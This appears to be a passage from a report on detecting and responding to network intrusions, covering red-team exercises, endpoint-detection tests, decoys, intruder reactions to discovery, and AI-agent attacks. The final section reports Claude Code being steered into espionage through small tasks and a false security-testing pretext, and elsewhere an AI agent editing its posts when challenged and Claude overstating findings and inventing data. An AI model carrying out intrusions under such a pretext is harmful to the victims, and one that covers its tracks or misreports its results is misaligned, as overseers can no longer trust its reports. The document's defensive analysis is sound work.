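The outcome was different at an operator that received a warning. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes an exercise in which the team's phishing emails failed. Endpoint detection blocked the program they delivered and raised an alert, which nobody read. The team then got in through a backdoor that an earlier security tester had left on a web server. It immediately told the operator about the backdoor so that real attackers could not use it too.

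The warning prompted the defenders to search their Linux servers. After a week they concluded that someone had used the access point to enter the internal network, and they declared an incident. Over several weeks they cut off much of the team's access, until it had programs running on only four machines. They also noticed someone using a powerful login key at unusual times and for unusually long periods. The behavioral baseline had worked, but only about a week after the team sent its contacts proof that it had full control of some sensitive systems.

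The same defenders missed nearly everything the team did on the Windows network, which the team controlled about two weeks after getting in. The defenders had no rules to flag unusual requests to the servers that manage accounts, and they had never properly set up monitoring between the public web servers and the internal network. One group of old computers had no endpoint detection, and the team stayed on them unnoticed throughout. The team did not find a way into the operational technology network, though it reached a screen for monitoring the plant's status and alarms.

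The agency in SILENTSHIELD also received a warning. The team told its contacts about the unpatched server soon after breaking in, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the fix and did not investigate the affected servers thoroughly. Outside warnings had started the investigations at Littleton and at most victims of the SolarWinds intruders, but these two exercises suggest that how an organization responds to a warning matters as much as getting one.

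### Thirteen provocations

At both infrastructure operators, the team ended with 13 actions meant to make defenders notice and respond, such as creating administrator accounts and sending out a large amount of fake sensitive data. The table shows what CISA learned about the defenders' reactions.

| Provocation | Operator tested in 2022 | Operator that had a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning machines inside the network | None | None reported |
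| Listing all accounts and computers | Collection stopped early; staff isolated and examined the machine | Staff identified the tool and temporarily blocked one of the team's addresses |
| Sending out 1 GB of data | None | A proxy probably blocked the first attempt; the second succeeded, and staff cut off the machine hours later |
| Unencrypted connection from a workstation to the outside | None | Staff blocked the connection |
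| The same from a server that manages accounts | None | None |
| Locking several administrators out | None | The accounts reopened automatically; no response from staff |
| New administrator accounts on a workstation and a server (two events) | None | Software removed the accounts' special rights; no alert |
| New account with control of the network | None | An alert existed, but someone had switched it off |
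| Moving to other machines with an administrator's account (two events) | None | None |
| Placing a well-known malicious file on a server that manages accounts | Antivirus software removed it | Endpoint protection removed it |
| Simulated ransomware | Four users reported it | Two of nine users reported it |

People responded to two of the 13 provocations at the operator tested in 2022 and to about four at the operator that had been warned. Even the higher figure overstates how well defenders detect attacks, because those defenders had already been fighting the team for weeks. The most discouraging result is that neither operator noticed the team using an administrator's account to move between machines, even though the team was no longer trying to hide.

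The reactions to the simulated ransomware show that people who see an attack may not report it. At the operator that had a warning, five people probably restarted their computers, and one kept closing the program and continued working. The two reports were still enough for the defenders to identify every machine that had run the program.

These figures help test the simple arithmetic of layered detection. In 2022, three of the 13 provocations (23%) drew some reaction. CISA also lists ten kinds of risky activity from the earlier, quieter phase that the operator could have caught. If each had independently carried a 23% risk of detection, the operator would have had only a 7% chance of missing all ten. The team was hiding at that stage, so its real risk was presumably lower, but the operator's near silence during the provocations also suggests that few people or tools were checking the relevant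 logs for such activity. More actions of the same sort would then hardly have raised the risk.

Three organizations are too small a sample to estimate a detection rate. But CISA says its teams commonly gain access to the system that manages a network's accounts, and rarely meet defenders who can secure and monitor that system quickly and effectively.

### What endpoint detection records

The organizations in all three exercises used endpoint protection and still missed most of what the team did, possibly because the products themselves detect too little. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, tests this by installing products from different makers in a laboratory network and imitating a known group's attacks. For each step, it notes whether the product recorded nothing, recorded the action without classifying it, or raised an alert, and how much the alert explained.

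*Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyzed about 16,400 results from 2018 to 2022 for products from 37 makers. In the 2022 round, half of the products recorded more than about 85% of the attack steps, and half raised an alert for at least 90% of the steps they recorded. A typical product therefore raised alerts for roughly three quarters of the attack steps. In the attacks that Picus simulated in its customers' networks in 2026, the figure was 14%.

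The two tests used different attacks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to need explaining. Product makers volunteer for MITRE's test and can change their products' settings during it. They also had little reason to limit alerts, because MITRE's results for those years did not count false alarms. A company that used the same settings might get more alerts than its analysts could handle. The laboratory result is best read as a measure of what a product can detect under favorable conditions.

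Vendors can also make the results sound better than they are. CrowdStrike advertised that it had detected all 20 steps of the 2020 test. Shen and colleagues point out that those steps consisted of 174 smaller ones. CrowdStrike's product recorded 152 of these and raised alerts for 64, or 37% of the total.

The gap between recording and alerting is widest for actions that resemble ordinary work. Products recorded 95% of the steps in which the attacker collected email, but raised alerts for only 38% of those they recorded. This is bad news for victims of espionage, since collecting email was the whole purpose of the State Department theft and an important part of the SolarWinds one. By contrast, products recorded only 43% of the steps that misused the digital passes Windows gives to running programs, but raised alerts for 81% of those they recorded.

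Recognizing an attack also requires linking its steps. For 25 of the 30 products in the 2022 round, the recorded steps on each machine formed an unbroken chain. An analyst could have reconstructed the attack from them, but the products did not necessarily do so. Shen and colleagues found no sign that any product used information from one machine to protect another, even when the attacker reused the same tools.

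MITRE's blocking tests somewhat support the idea that longer attacks are easier to recognize. When the attack ran through a whole sequence, from a malicious document or a stolen password to the theft of more passwords, 21 of 22 products stopped it at some point. When MITRE tested two steps on their own, copying a disk and copying the system's settings, only 12 products stopped the attack. Part of the difference may come from the choice of steps, because administrators also copy disks. Waiting for more evidence also lets the attacker get further. In the sequence that began with a stolen password, only about half of the products had acted by the time the attacker was running an unknown program and contacting an outside server.

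Later rounds of MITRE's evaluations put more weight on false alarms. In 2024, some products had higher false-alarm rates than detection rates, according to CyberScoop. MITRE (2025) then changed the detection test to favor a small number of informative alerts, in a round that imitated a criminal group and a Chinese espionage group. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that some products raised a handful of alerts for each attack and others raised hundreds, although the products with few alerts had not necessarily detected less. Three of the 11 products blocked harmless activity in a test that contained no attack. MITRE also dropped one test because it was too hard to tell the attacker's changes to login settings from an administrator's. Many products could not monitor devices that lacked the maker's software.

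It is unclear whether the products have kept improving. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks did not take part in MITRE's 2025 evaluations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* reports that MITRE warns against comparing results from different years, because the attacks differ too much. That warning also applies to the improvement that Shen and colleagues found up to 2022.

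### When an alert has nothing to do with the attack

A security product can raise an alert during an attack without having detected the attack itself. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) ran an automated attack tool 20 times against eight machines protected by Microsoft Defender XDR, a widely used commercial product. They work for the company that makes the attack tool, so they have an interest in showing that defenses are hard to set up well.

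In the runs compared, Defender detected between 86% and 100% of events but prevented at most 15%. The detection figure is less impressive than it looks, because most of the events must come from Defender's own records, and Defender will have detected nearly all of those. The merged records of attack and defense contain 9,880 events for the four runs used as starting points, whereas the attack tool logged only about 2,388 events in all 20 runs.

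Prinos and Brush also checked individual rules against the attacker's record. One rule, meant to stop password theft, fired 55 times while the tool made 370 attempts to steal passwords. None of the 55 alerts came within a minute of a matching attempt, and most concerned harmless Windows activity. A company that counted only the alerts would have thought the rule was working. Defender can also make a rule look less effective than it is, because it reports such events at most once an hour for each program. A defender would need the attacker's record to discover either error.

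An accident in the same experiment is better evidence for layered detection. In early trials, alerts from one run carried over into the next. They added up until Defender rated the machines as high risk and automatically isolated machines and blocked accounts. This stopped the attack tool before it could steal passwords or move on, and several runs in a row produced almost no data. The researchers had to clear the old alerts between runs. A noisy attacker who keeps returning to the same network can evidently provoke a response that no single attack would have caused.

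But this automatic response was hard to predict. On the same machines with the same settings, Defender blocked 111 actions in one run and 991 in another two days later. Of the tool's accounts, it blocked essentially only the one through which the tool had first entered.

### Professional attackers among decoys

Better rules and more diligent analysts can reduce false alarms, but a decoy nearly eliminates them because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch it. The best evidence on whether skilled people fall for decoys comes from an experiment with more than 130 professional red-teamers, described in *The Tularosa Study* by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues.

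Each participant attacked a separate copy of a simulated company network with 25 Windows and 25 Linux machines. In some copies, the researchers had added 50 decoys, which answered scans almost exactly as real machines did, but every attempt to break into them failed. The researchers also told some participants, both with and without decoys, that the network might contain deception. This produced four groups, with close to random assignment. The participants had to imagine that they were already inside the network and collect as much useful information as they could without endangering later operations.

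Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analyzed a full day's work by 123 of the participants. The table shows average progress per person on two of their measures. The last column shows how often a monitoring tool, later run on the recorded traffic, flagged attempts to use one well-known Windows flaw against real machines.

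| Group | Participants | Successful break-ins reported | Flagged attempts on real machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, not told | 35 | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| No decoys, told | 28 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Decoys, not told | 30 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Decoys, told | 30 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Decoys clearly hindered the participants. More than half of the commands that named a target's address included the address of a decoy. Thirteen people in the groups without decoys copied out valuable files, compared with six in the groups with decoys. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. One participant who faced no decoys boasted that they had taken over every machine in the domain. Another, who faced decoys without knowing it, complained of frustration and thought little on the network was exploitable.

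Every participant whose network contained decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine. The first alert came after an average of 21 minutes for participants who had not been told about deception and 12 minutes for those who had. Both times are well below the 48 minutes that intruders take on average to move beyond the first machine, according to CrowdStrike, so a defender who read the first alert immediately would have had a good chance of acting in time.

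But the experiment was very favorable to decoys. Half of the machines were fake, and a single packet of data sent to one of them raised an alert. Anyone who scanned the whole network would touch a decoy. Even an intruder who picked five machines at random would have had a 97% chance of hitting at least one. If only 5 of 100 machines were decoys, the chance would be 23%.

A patient intruder chooses machines deliberately. Volt Typhoon's operators read login records and looked through saved connections, which mostly lead to machines that staff use. A decoy that nobody logs in to would not appear there. Against such an intruder, defenders need decoys that look useful to someone already inside the network, such as a fake password file or an account that no program needs. CISA recommends decoy service accounts to organizations like the operator it tested in 2022. If one of the 610 accounts whose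 passwords the team stole had been a decoy, the theft might have exposed the team. In SILENTSHIELD, the team took its most valuable passwords from a forgotten file on a shared drive, which would have been a good place for a fake password file.

### Should defenders reveal that they use decoys?

In this experiment, warning the attackers about deception seems to have hindered them instead of helping them. Among participants who faced decoys, those told that there might be deception set off about 19,700 decoy alerts each, compared with 12,100 for those who were not told. The warned participants also targeted more decoys and made the fewest flagged attempts on real machines. Some went looking for the deception, and one admitted to probably wasting a lot of time on it.

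The warning may have made some of them more careful too. Only 11 of the warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the unwarned ones. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues attribute this to the warned participants making less progress, and see no evidence that they avoided the decoys. Less progress and more caution could both have contributed. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys.

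Warning participants about decoys without deploying any had no statistically significant effect, although some of those participants blamed their failures on traps that did not exist. A company therefore cannot rely on a warning alone. The result suggests that defenders lose little by telling attackers that decoys exist, as long as they don't reveal which machines are fake.

Real intruders may behave differently. The participants had a day for work that most of them said normally takes a week or longer, and they didn't risk arrest or the loss of a valuable foothold by touching a decoy. Spies with years to spend could probe more slowly. The researchers also tested many measures and omitted comparisons that showed no significant difference, so some of the weaker findings may be due to chance. But their decoys were simple, and more convincing ones might do better. *The Moonraker Study*, another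 controlled experiment, by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, found that deception on individual computers also prevented participants from completing a data theft.

The experiment had no human defenders, so it tested only whether decoys would produce alerts. At the federal agency in SILENTSHIELD, endpoint detection flagged the red team's first program, but this did not help because nobody was reading the alerts. Someone would still have to read a decoy's alert, even though it is far less likely to be false.

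## What intruders do once they are noticed

After recognizing an attack, the defender still has to get the intruder out, and the intruder may notice the attempt. In SILENTSHIELD, the red team watched administrators investigate the servers it had taken over, then reinstalled its program elsewhere. Real intruders have fought to keep their access, hurried to break into more networks and encrypted their victims' servers. A defender who spots intruders but can't fully remove them may end up worse off than before.

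### A fight inside the State Department's network

In FRONTLINE's interview *Ellen Nakashima* (2017), the Washington Post reporter says that Russian spies used to leave when defenders found and expelled them, go quiet for perhaps a year and then come back.

In November 2014, intruders working for a Russian spy agency fought to stay in the State Department's unclassified network, which they had entered with several officials' login details. Whenever defenders from the NSA and the FBI cut the connection between the malware and its control server, the intruders set up a new one. This went on for about 24 hours, according to Washington Post reporting reproduced in the Atlantic Council's *It Took ‘Hand to Hand’ Cyber Combat*. Richard Ledgett, then deputy director of the NSA, said such resistance was new, according to Defense One's *Once Stealthy, Russian Hackers Now Go Toe to Toe with US Defenders*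 (2017). Ledgett placed the fight in late 2015, but the NSA later confirmed it happened in 2014, according to Nextgov's *NSA Engaged in Massive Battle with Russian Hackers in 2014* (2017).

The defenders won with help that few victims could expect. De Volkskrant's *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections* reports that hackers from the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had broken into the group's network in Moscow that summer and had access to the security camera outside its office. The Dutch warned the Americans about the group's break-in and told them where the control servers were, and Ledgett said the NSA could see the intruders preparing their next moves. An ordinary company would have had to guess where the next connection would appear. The newspaper relied on anonymous sources, but the Post's sources also described an ally with access to the cameras.

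Even with this help, the defenders evicted the intruders too late to contain the breach. De Volkskrant reports that the intruders had already used their access to send a White House employee an email that seemed to come from the State Department. The employee entered a password on a fake page, which let the intruders into the White House's unclassified network.

FireEye's Kevin Mandia noticed a similar change while investigating a breach of a US government agency in August 2014. The intruders knew that investigators were watching them but stayed, and around that time Russian hackers began putting less effort into erasing their traces. Intruders who care less about exposure are easier to notice but apparently harder to remove. The change did not last. De Volkskrant links the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service, which later took care to stay hidden in the SolarWinds campaign.

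### Exchange, 2021: a rush before the fix

Intruders can also react when someone discovers their method. In January 2021, attackers began using several zero-days in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, which many organizations run on their own machines. According to Unit 42, the Danish security company Dubex noticed an attack on a client on January 18 and reported it to Microsoft on January 27. Dubex told SearchSecurity that it had stopped the attack before it did any harm, and that the attackers seemed to be targeting a small number of organizations.

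By February 18, Microsoft planned to release a fix on March 9. DomainTools reports that several organizations saw widespread scanning for Exchange servers on February 27 and 28. As reports of attacks surged, Microsoft released the fix a week early, on March 2. The security company ESET found that many more groups began breaking into Exchange servers the next day. It counted at least ten groups and found back doors on more than 5,000 servers in over 115 countries, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Exchange servers targeted by 'at least ten hacker groups'*.

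Nick Weaver, quoted by Schneier in *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack*, thought the original attacker knew or guessed that the flaws would soon be worthless, which would explain the rush. A back door installed before a fix usually keeps working afterward, so an attacker who expects a fix has reason to break into as many servers as possible first.

A deadline can make an attacker much less cautious. Suppose each additional break-in carries a 1% risk of exposing a flaw that would otherwise stay usable for another 500 days. The attacker then loses an average of five days of use per break-in. If a fix is due in ten days, the average loss falls to a tenth of a day, so even victims of little value become worth attacking.

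But the rush may not have been a reaction to discovery. ESET concluded that several groups knew the details of the flaws before the fix came out, according to HealthITSecurity's *APT Hackers Targeting Unpatched, On-Prem Microsoft Exchange Servers*. A leak or sale of those details could have caused a jump in attacks even if no group knew that Microsoft was preparing a fix. The increase after March 2 is easier to explain, because once the fix was out, every attacker could tell that unpatched servers were vulnerable and would not stay so for long.

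### Barracuda, 2023: new malware within a day or so

The Barracuda campaign is clearer evidence that intruders respond to discovery, because investigators could follow one group's changes day by day. Barracuda sells an appliance that checks incoming email for spam and malware. Suspected Chinese spies had been exploiting a zero-day in it since at least October 10, 2022, according to Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) in *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor*. They broke in by emailing the appliance a malicious attachment. The emails were badly written and some still contained placeholder text, probably so that anyone who saw one would dismiss it as spam.

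Barracuda discovered the campaign on May 19, 2023, 221 days after the earliest known attack, and began sending out fixes on May 21. By May 22, the spies had altered two of their back doors to keep the fixes from working. They also renamed one, which had resembled a Barracuda mail service, to look like an ordinary system tool. Barracuda didn't announce the flaw publicly until May 23, so the spies made these changes in response to the fixes, not the announcement. From May 22 to 24, they intensively targeted victims in at least 16 countries.

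The spies also prepared to lose most of their access. On May 30 they began installing a new back door, Depthcharge, which investigators found on about 2.6% of the compromised appliances. They put another, Skipjack, on 5.8%, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Depthcharge's targets included government bodies and technology companies. SecurityWeek reports that this second wave, in early June, was the most intense activity of the campaign. The spies were apparently willing to give up most of their victims and concentrated on the ones they valued most.

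Fixing the flaw that let intruders in does not remove those who have already created another way in. On June 6, Barracuda again advised affected customers to isolate and replace their appliances. Larsen and colleagues also urged customers to search the rest of their networks, because the spies had sometimes moved from the appliance to other machines.

Mandiant thinks the spies had prepared the extra back doors in case someone discovered the campaign, according to TechTarget. So their quick reaction to the fixes doesn't show how quickly an unprepared group could have responded. But any group that expects to stay for months has time to prepare.

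### MGM, 2023: an encrypted network after a shutdown

Intruders got into MGM Resorts, which owns many of the large casinos in Las Vegas, by tricking a help desk for technical staff. The defenders noticed them within about two days. MGM's chief executive, Bill Hornbuckle, said that the company began shutting down systems to protect its data, and that the criminals noticed and shut down the rest (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *‘Corporate terrorism at its finest’*, 2023). The telephones, room keys, and hotel and casino systems did not work for the next four or five days.

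The ransomware group ALPHV published its own account of the MGM incident on September 14. *AlphV responds to MGM incident and sloppy reporting* (Dissent, 2023) reproduced the statement. The two sides' accounts agree only in part.

| Point | MGM | ALPHV |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Estimated as the evening of Thursday, September 7 | In the network since Friday, September 8 |
| Shutdown | MGM shut down systems after it detected the intruders | The same; mainly on Sunday, September 10 |
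| Encryption | The criminals disabled the remaining systems | Ransomware on more than 100 servers that run virtual machines, on September 11 |
| Contact | The ransom note came days after the discovery | Several attempts to reach MGM before the encryption |
| Stolen data | Personal details of some customers, but no payment card numbers | Data stolen, but the group could not yet say whether it included personal details |

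MGM's statements come from Hornbuckle's public remarks, Insurance Journal's *MGM Hackers Waited for Days Before Issuing Their Ransom Demands* (2023) and a filing with the US securities regulator. The filing, MGM Resorts International (2023), estimated the damage to earnings at about $100 million. Hornbuckle mentioned encryption keys, which fits ALPHV's claim that it encrypted servers, but the number of servers and the exact date come only from the criminals. Neither account is neutral, because ALPHV wanted to embarrass MGM into paying and MGM wanted its shutdown to look like a success.

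In both accounts, the defenders acted first and the worst of the attack came afterward. According to ALPHV, MGM shut down some of the servers that handled employees' logins, but the criminals kept the highest administrator rights in both the login system and MGM's cloud. If this is true, MGM disrupted its own work but left the criminals able to disrupt it further.

This does not prove that the shutdown provoked the encryption. Ransomware groups routinely encrypt servers to extort money, and ALPHV would probably have done so even if MGM had noticed nothing, perhaps after stealing more data. The shutdown may have affected when the encryption happened more than whether it happened. ALPHV says it attacked because MGM did not answer, but it was negotiating for money and had a reason to blame MGM for the damage.

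### What decides the response

Intruders have responded to discovery in roughly five ways, and several have combined them:

- They leave quietly and return later, as Russian spies usually did before 2014.
- They cover their tracks by deleting logs or changing the dates on files, which makes it harder to work out what they took. In one test, an AI agent edited its posts when challenged.
- They dig in by replacing lost access or adding new back doors, as at the State Department and in the Barracuda campaign. Triton's intruders also stayed after the first shutdown and kept working on their malware.
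- They speed up, as the Barracuda spies did in late May and the Exchange attackers may have done.
- They destroy data or disable systems, as at MGM.

What intruders do once they are noticed seems to depend most on their goal. Ransomware criminals plan to reveal themselves anyway, so they lose little by encrypting servers once the victim has noticed them, and if they wait, they may lose the chance. Spies usually gain nothing by destroying a network, because they want more information from it later.

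Once noticed, intruders can do only what their remaining access allows. The MGM intruders could disable much of the company because defenders had not yet removed their administrator rights. An intruder with one stolen password and no back door can do little but leave. The Barracuda spies had compromised so many appliances that they could lose most of them and still keep the most valuable ones.

The choice also depends on how much the intruder would lose by being exposed. Once Barracuda had found the zero-day, the spies had lost their most valuable secret, so they had little more to lose by being conspicuous for a few days. The potential loss can change while an intruder is inside. If Volt Typhoon's purpose is to disrupt services in a war, it would probably leave or hide if discovered in peacetime, because sabotage would reveal the plan and could bring retaliation. If discovered in a crisis,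 it might carry out the sabotage at once.

Four famous cases can't show how common each response is. An intruder who leaves quietly is less likely to make the news, and the victim may never learn whether the intruder left or found a better hiding place. These cases therefore probably overrepresent fights and destruction.

### Twenty-two seconds and three and a half hours

Criminals often divide an attack between two groups. The first breaks into many networks, for example with malicious advertisements, and passes the access to the second, which steals data or installs ransomware. The median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Mandiant explains that the first group used to sell the access on a criminal market but now often installs the second group's tools during the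 break-in. In 2025, 30% of ransomware attacks began with such an earlier break-in, twice the share in 2024.

The timeline in the table below shows what this means for a human defender. The defender's times come from the database intrusion at the supercomputing center in Illinois. The attacker's times are Mandiant's median hand-off time and CrowdStrike's 2024 average of 48 minutes for moving beyond the first machine.

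| Time after entry | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| 22 seconds | A second group has access | No alert |
| 2 minutes | Works on the first machine | First alert |
| 48 minutes | Reaches another machine | Nobody has recognized the attack |
| 3 hours 29 minutes | Has had 2 hours 41 minutes to spread | An analyst recognizes the attack and cuts off the server |

In 2022, an analyst this slow would have acted more than four and a half hours before the median hand-off. By 2025, no analyst could have acted before it, because the second group had access before the first alert. A better-staffed team might respond much faster than the one in Illinois, which was attacked in the middle of the night. If someone read the alert after 10 minutes, checked it for 15 and isolated the machine in 5, the intruder would be cut off 32 minutes after entry, with 16 minutes to spare. That margin is not safe, since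 many intruders are probably faster than the average.

Defenders usually have longer than 22 seconds to limit the damage. That figure measures when the second group gets access, and the group may not use it until much later. In the Mandiant and Sophos cases, criminals typically took days to steal data or demand a ransom. A defender who needs three and a half hours is too late to keep the attack to one machine, but usually early enough to prevent the theft or the encryption.

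Mandiant therefore advises defenders to treat even minor malware alerts as urgent and to clean the machine before a person in the second group starts working on it. The advice is sound for one machine, but hard to follow for a team already overloaded with alerts. Software can isolate a machine within seconds. A false alarm on a laptop interrupts an employee's work, so automatic isolation is easier to justify there than on a server a hospital depends on.

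After detection, the time the defender needs to remove *all* of the intruder's access matters most. If ALPHV's date is right, MGM's defenders knew about the intruders two or three days before the encryption, so recognizing the attack was not their main problem.

Attackers can also make recovery harder while the defender is still responding. Mandiant found that ransomware groups in 2025 systematically targeted backups, login systems and the software that manages virtual machines. Some deleted backups from cloud storage. Others encrypted the storage that holds the virtual machines, which disables all of them at once and avoids any endpoint detection running inside them. Some also locked defenders out of their own emergency accounts. A victim who detects the attack at this stage may have to choose between paying the ransom and rebuilding the network.

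### Watching before evicting

Responders often watch an intruder silently for days or weeks before acting. They want to find every stolen account, back door and compromised machine first, and then remove them all within a few hours. If they delete one back door as soon as they find it, the intruder learns that someone is looking and can install others that the responders don't know about.

Responders therefore try to hide their preparations. When the State Department shut down its unclassified email for a weekend in 2014, it said it was doing maintenance. A former official told the Post that this was a cover story to keep the Russians from realizing the government was about to expel them from the network. At Littleton, federal officials left Volt Typhoon in the utility's network for about a month to observe the group. Responders also have to keep their plans out of any mailbox the intruder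 can read.

The benefit of waiting depends on how many ways back in the intruder has. Suppose there are five, and the responders have an independent 80% chance of finding each one on the first day. Their chance of finding all five that day is 33%. If another week of watching raises the chance for each to 95%, the chance of finding all five rises to 77%.

The risk of waiting to evict an intruder depends on the kind of intruder. If a spy has a 0.5% chance each day of doing serious harm, a week of watching carries a risk of about 3%, which may be worth accepting to evict the spy completely. If a ransomware group has a 10% chance each day of starting to encrypt files, the risk over the same week is 52%. Responders often don't know at first which kind they face, since both may begin by stealing passwords and exploring the network.

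Watching a spy also has a drawback, because the theft continues. Storm-0558 read six more State Department accounts after the department had confirmed the intrusion, although the delay was not a deliberate period of observation. Microsoft released the Exchange fix 34 days after Dubex's report to the company. It needed some of that time to prepare and test the fix, but customers who didn't know about the flaws could not protect themselves in the meantime.

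A supplier cannot secretly evict intruders from all its customers' networks. Barracuda had to send fixes to appliances that the spies controlled, so the spies could see the fixes arrive. Microsoft was better placed when it shut out Storm-0558, because one change on its own systems invalidated the stolen key everywhere.

Responders who watch an intruder can reduce the risk by first copying important data to a place the intruder cannot reach. They can also decide in advance which actions, such as an attempt to delete backups, will make them stop watching, and have someone ready at all hours to disconnect the affected systems. When the intruder has reached only one machine, responders have little to learn by waiting, and isolating that machine immediately is usually better. A very fast attacker may leave no time for any of this, because the action that was supposed to make responders stop watching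 may already be the start of the damage.

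## People attacking with AI agents: the campaign of September 2025 and later cases

Since 2025, some attackers have used AI agents to do most of the work of a break-in. An agent can work faster than a person and attack many victims at once, which leaves defenders less time to respond. But many of these agents run on an AI company's service, so the attack also leaves traces there, outside the attacker's control.

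### Thirty targets and one AI service

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, noticed suspicious activity on its service. It concluded with high confidence that the users belonged to a group backed by the Chinese state, which it named GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

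The group used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. People chose the targets, and a program divided each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing defenses. Claude found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords, moved to other machines and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence.

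Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack, mainly to approve the next stage. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval.

According to Anthropic, the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. The company does not say which measurement raised the alert or how long the group had been active by then. At the peak, the agents made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic cites this pace as proof that the AI was working largely alone, not as the trigger for detection, but the volume of requests very likely helped expose the group. The announcement originally said thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day. Thousands per second would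 stand out on almost any service, but a programmer running several agents might also send a few per second.

Anthropic spent ten days investigating, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. The first ban may have warned the group, and banning accounts could not remove the group from a victim's network. In one example, Claude had created a backdoor account, and Anthropic found signs that the group had passed lasting access to other teams. For those victims, detection came after the theft and did not end the intrusion.

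Anthropic says that it detected the activity itself and then notified organizations, and it mentions no victim that noticed first. Probably no victim had alerted Anthropic, although one may have seen an intruder without knowing that Claude was involved. Victims had plenty to see, because the group relied overwhelmingly on common open-source tools, including network scanners and password crackers, and its agents tried stolen passwords on one internal system after another.

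Claude's errors may have added to the traces, because a victim's system can record a failed login when an attacker tries an invented password. Anthropic's full report says that Claude "frequently overstated findings" and occasionally made up data, including passwords that did not work. The announcement says only that it "occasionally" invented passwords or presented public information as secret. Mistaking public information for a secret wastes the attacker's time but gives the victim nothing to detect. Neither document gives a count of the errors, so we can't calculate an error rate.

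Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) think such errors are fading. They point to curl, a widely used data-transfer tool. In 2025, AI-written reports of imaginary flaws flooded programs that reward people for finding bugs, but by 2026 curl was receiving more reports of confirmed flaws than it had before AI. This is only indirect evidence about breaking into networks, because it concerns finding flaws in software.

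### What outsiders could not check

*Anthropic's AI Attack Story* criticizes Anthropic for publishing no internet addresses, file fingerprints, sample commands or logs from the campaign. Security companies usually publish such details, as FireEye did after finding the SolarWinds back door.

The criticism is fair, because without the details outsiders cannot check the estimate of 80 to 90% or the link to China, and a victim that Anthropic overlooked had little to search for. Fingerprints of common tools would have helped less than the addresses the group used, because legitimate testers run the same tools. This doesn't make it likely that Anthropic invented the campaign, which was embarrassing for a company that trains Claude to refuse such work. But the announcement also advertised Claude's capabilities, so the company had an interest in how people understood the case.

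### A water utility in Monterrey

Outside researchers had much better evidence for a later campaign because they recovered the attacker's files. Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, someone used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies, according to the security company Gambit. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions* reports that the stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records. But Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media.

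This campaign stood out much less on the AI companies' services than GTG-1002's did. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reports 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands. The attacker averaged about 15 prompts a day over two and a half months, fewer than many programmers write. An alert based on volume or pace might never have gone off.

The victims had more chances to notice, with about 590 commands per agency if the commands were spread evenly over the nine agencies. If each command had carried an independent 2% risk of detection, the chance of going unnoticed at a given agency would have been less than 1 in 100,000. Yet the researchers discovered the campaign only after recovering materials from the attacker's servers, according to Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental*. Either the agencies shared large blind spots, or some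 noticed the attack and didn't disclose it.

In January 2026, the attacker also broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* analyzes more than 350 files from the campaign, most of them attack scripts written by AI. The attacker asked Claude to explore the network, and within hours Claude found a server that connects the utility's operational technology with its office computers. The attacker had shown no interest in industrial systems and no real knowledge of them, but Claude, unprompted, identified the server as a valuable target and a possible way into the plant's controls.

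The server's login page required a single password. Claude researched the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of default passwords and passwords tailored to the utility, and ran a large automated guessing attack, but every guess failed. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker then turned to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the control systems.

The attack stopped at this point because the password was not on Claude's lists. This was hardening, which worked whether or not anyone was watching. Dragos' article does not describe any log or alert from the utility, and the attacker's scripts show only what Claude tried. Mass password guessing is among the easiest attacks to detect, because the server only has to count failed logins. If the server counted them and nobody looked, the utility missed a clear warning that someone was already in its office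 network.

Dragos recommends monitoring industrial networks as well as protecting them, because it expects prevention alone to fail more often as AI improves. The company sells such monitoring, but this case supports its advice. If one guess had been right, the utility would have needed another layer to stop the attacker or notice the entry.

The AI gave the attacker knowledge that once took time or expertise to acquire. It also wrote new tools quickly. One script of 17,000 lines combined 49 functions for exploring networks, stealing passwords and moving between machines, and Claude revised it whenever something failed. New code may not match fingerprints from earlier attacks, but endpoint detection can still recognize its actions. Dragos saw no new techniques against industrial systems. Recognizing a way into a plant is also far easier than manipulating its machinery, which the attackers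 at Petro Rabigh failed to do despite having months to prepare.

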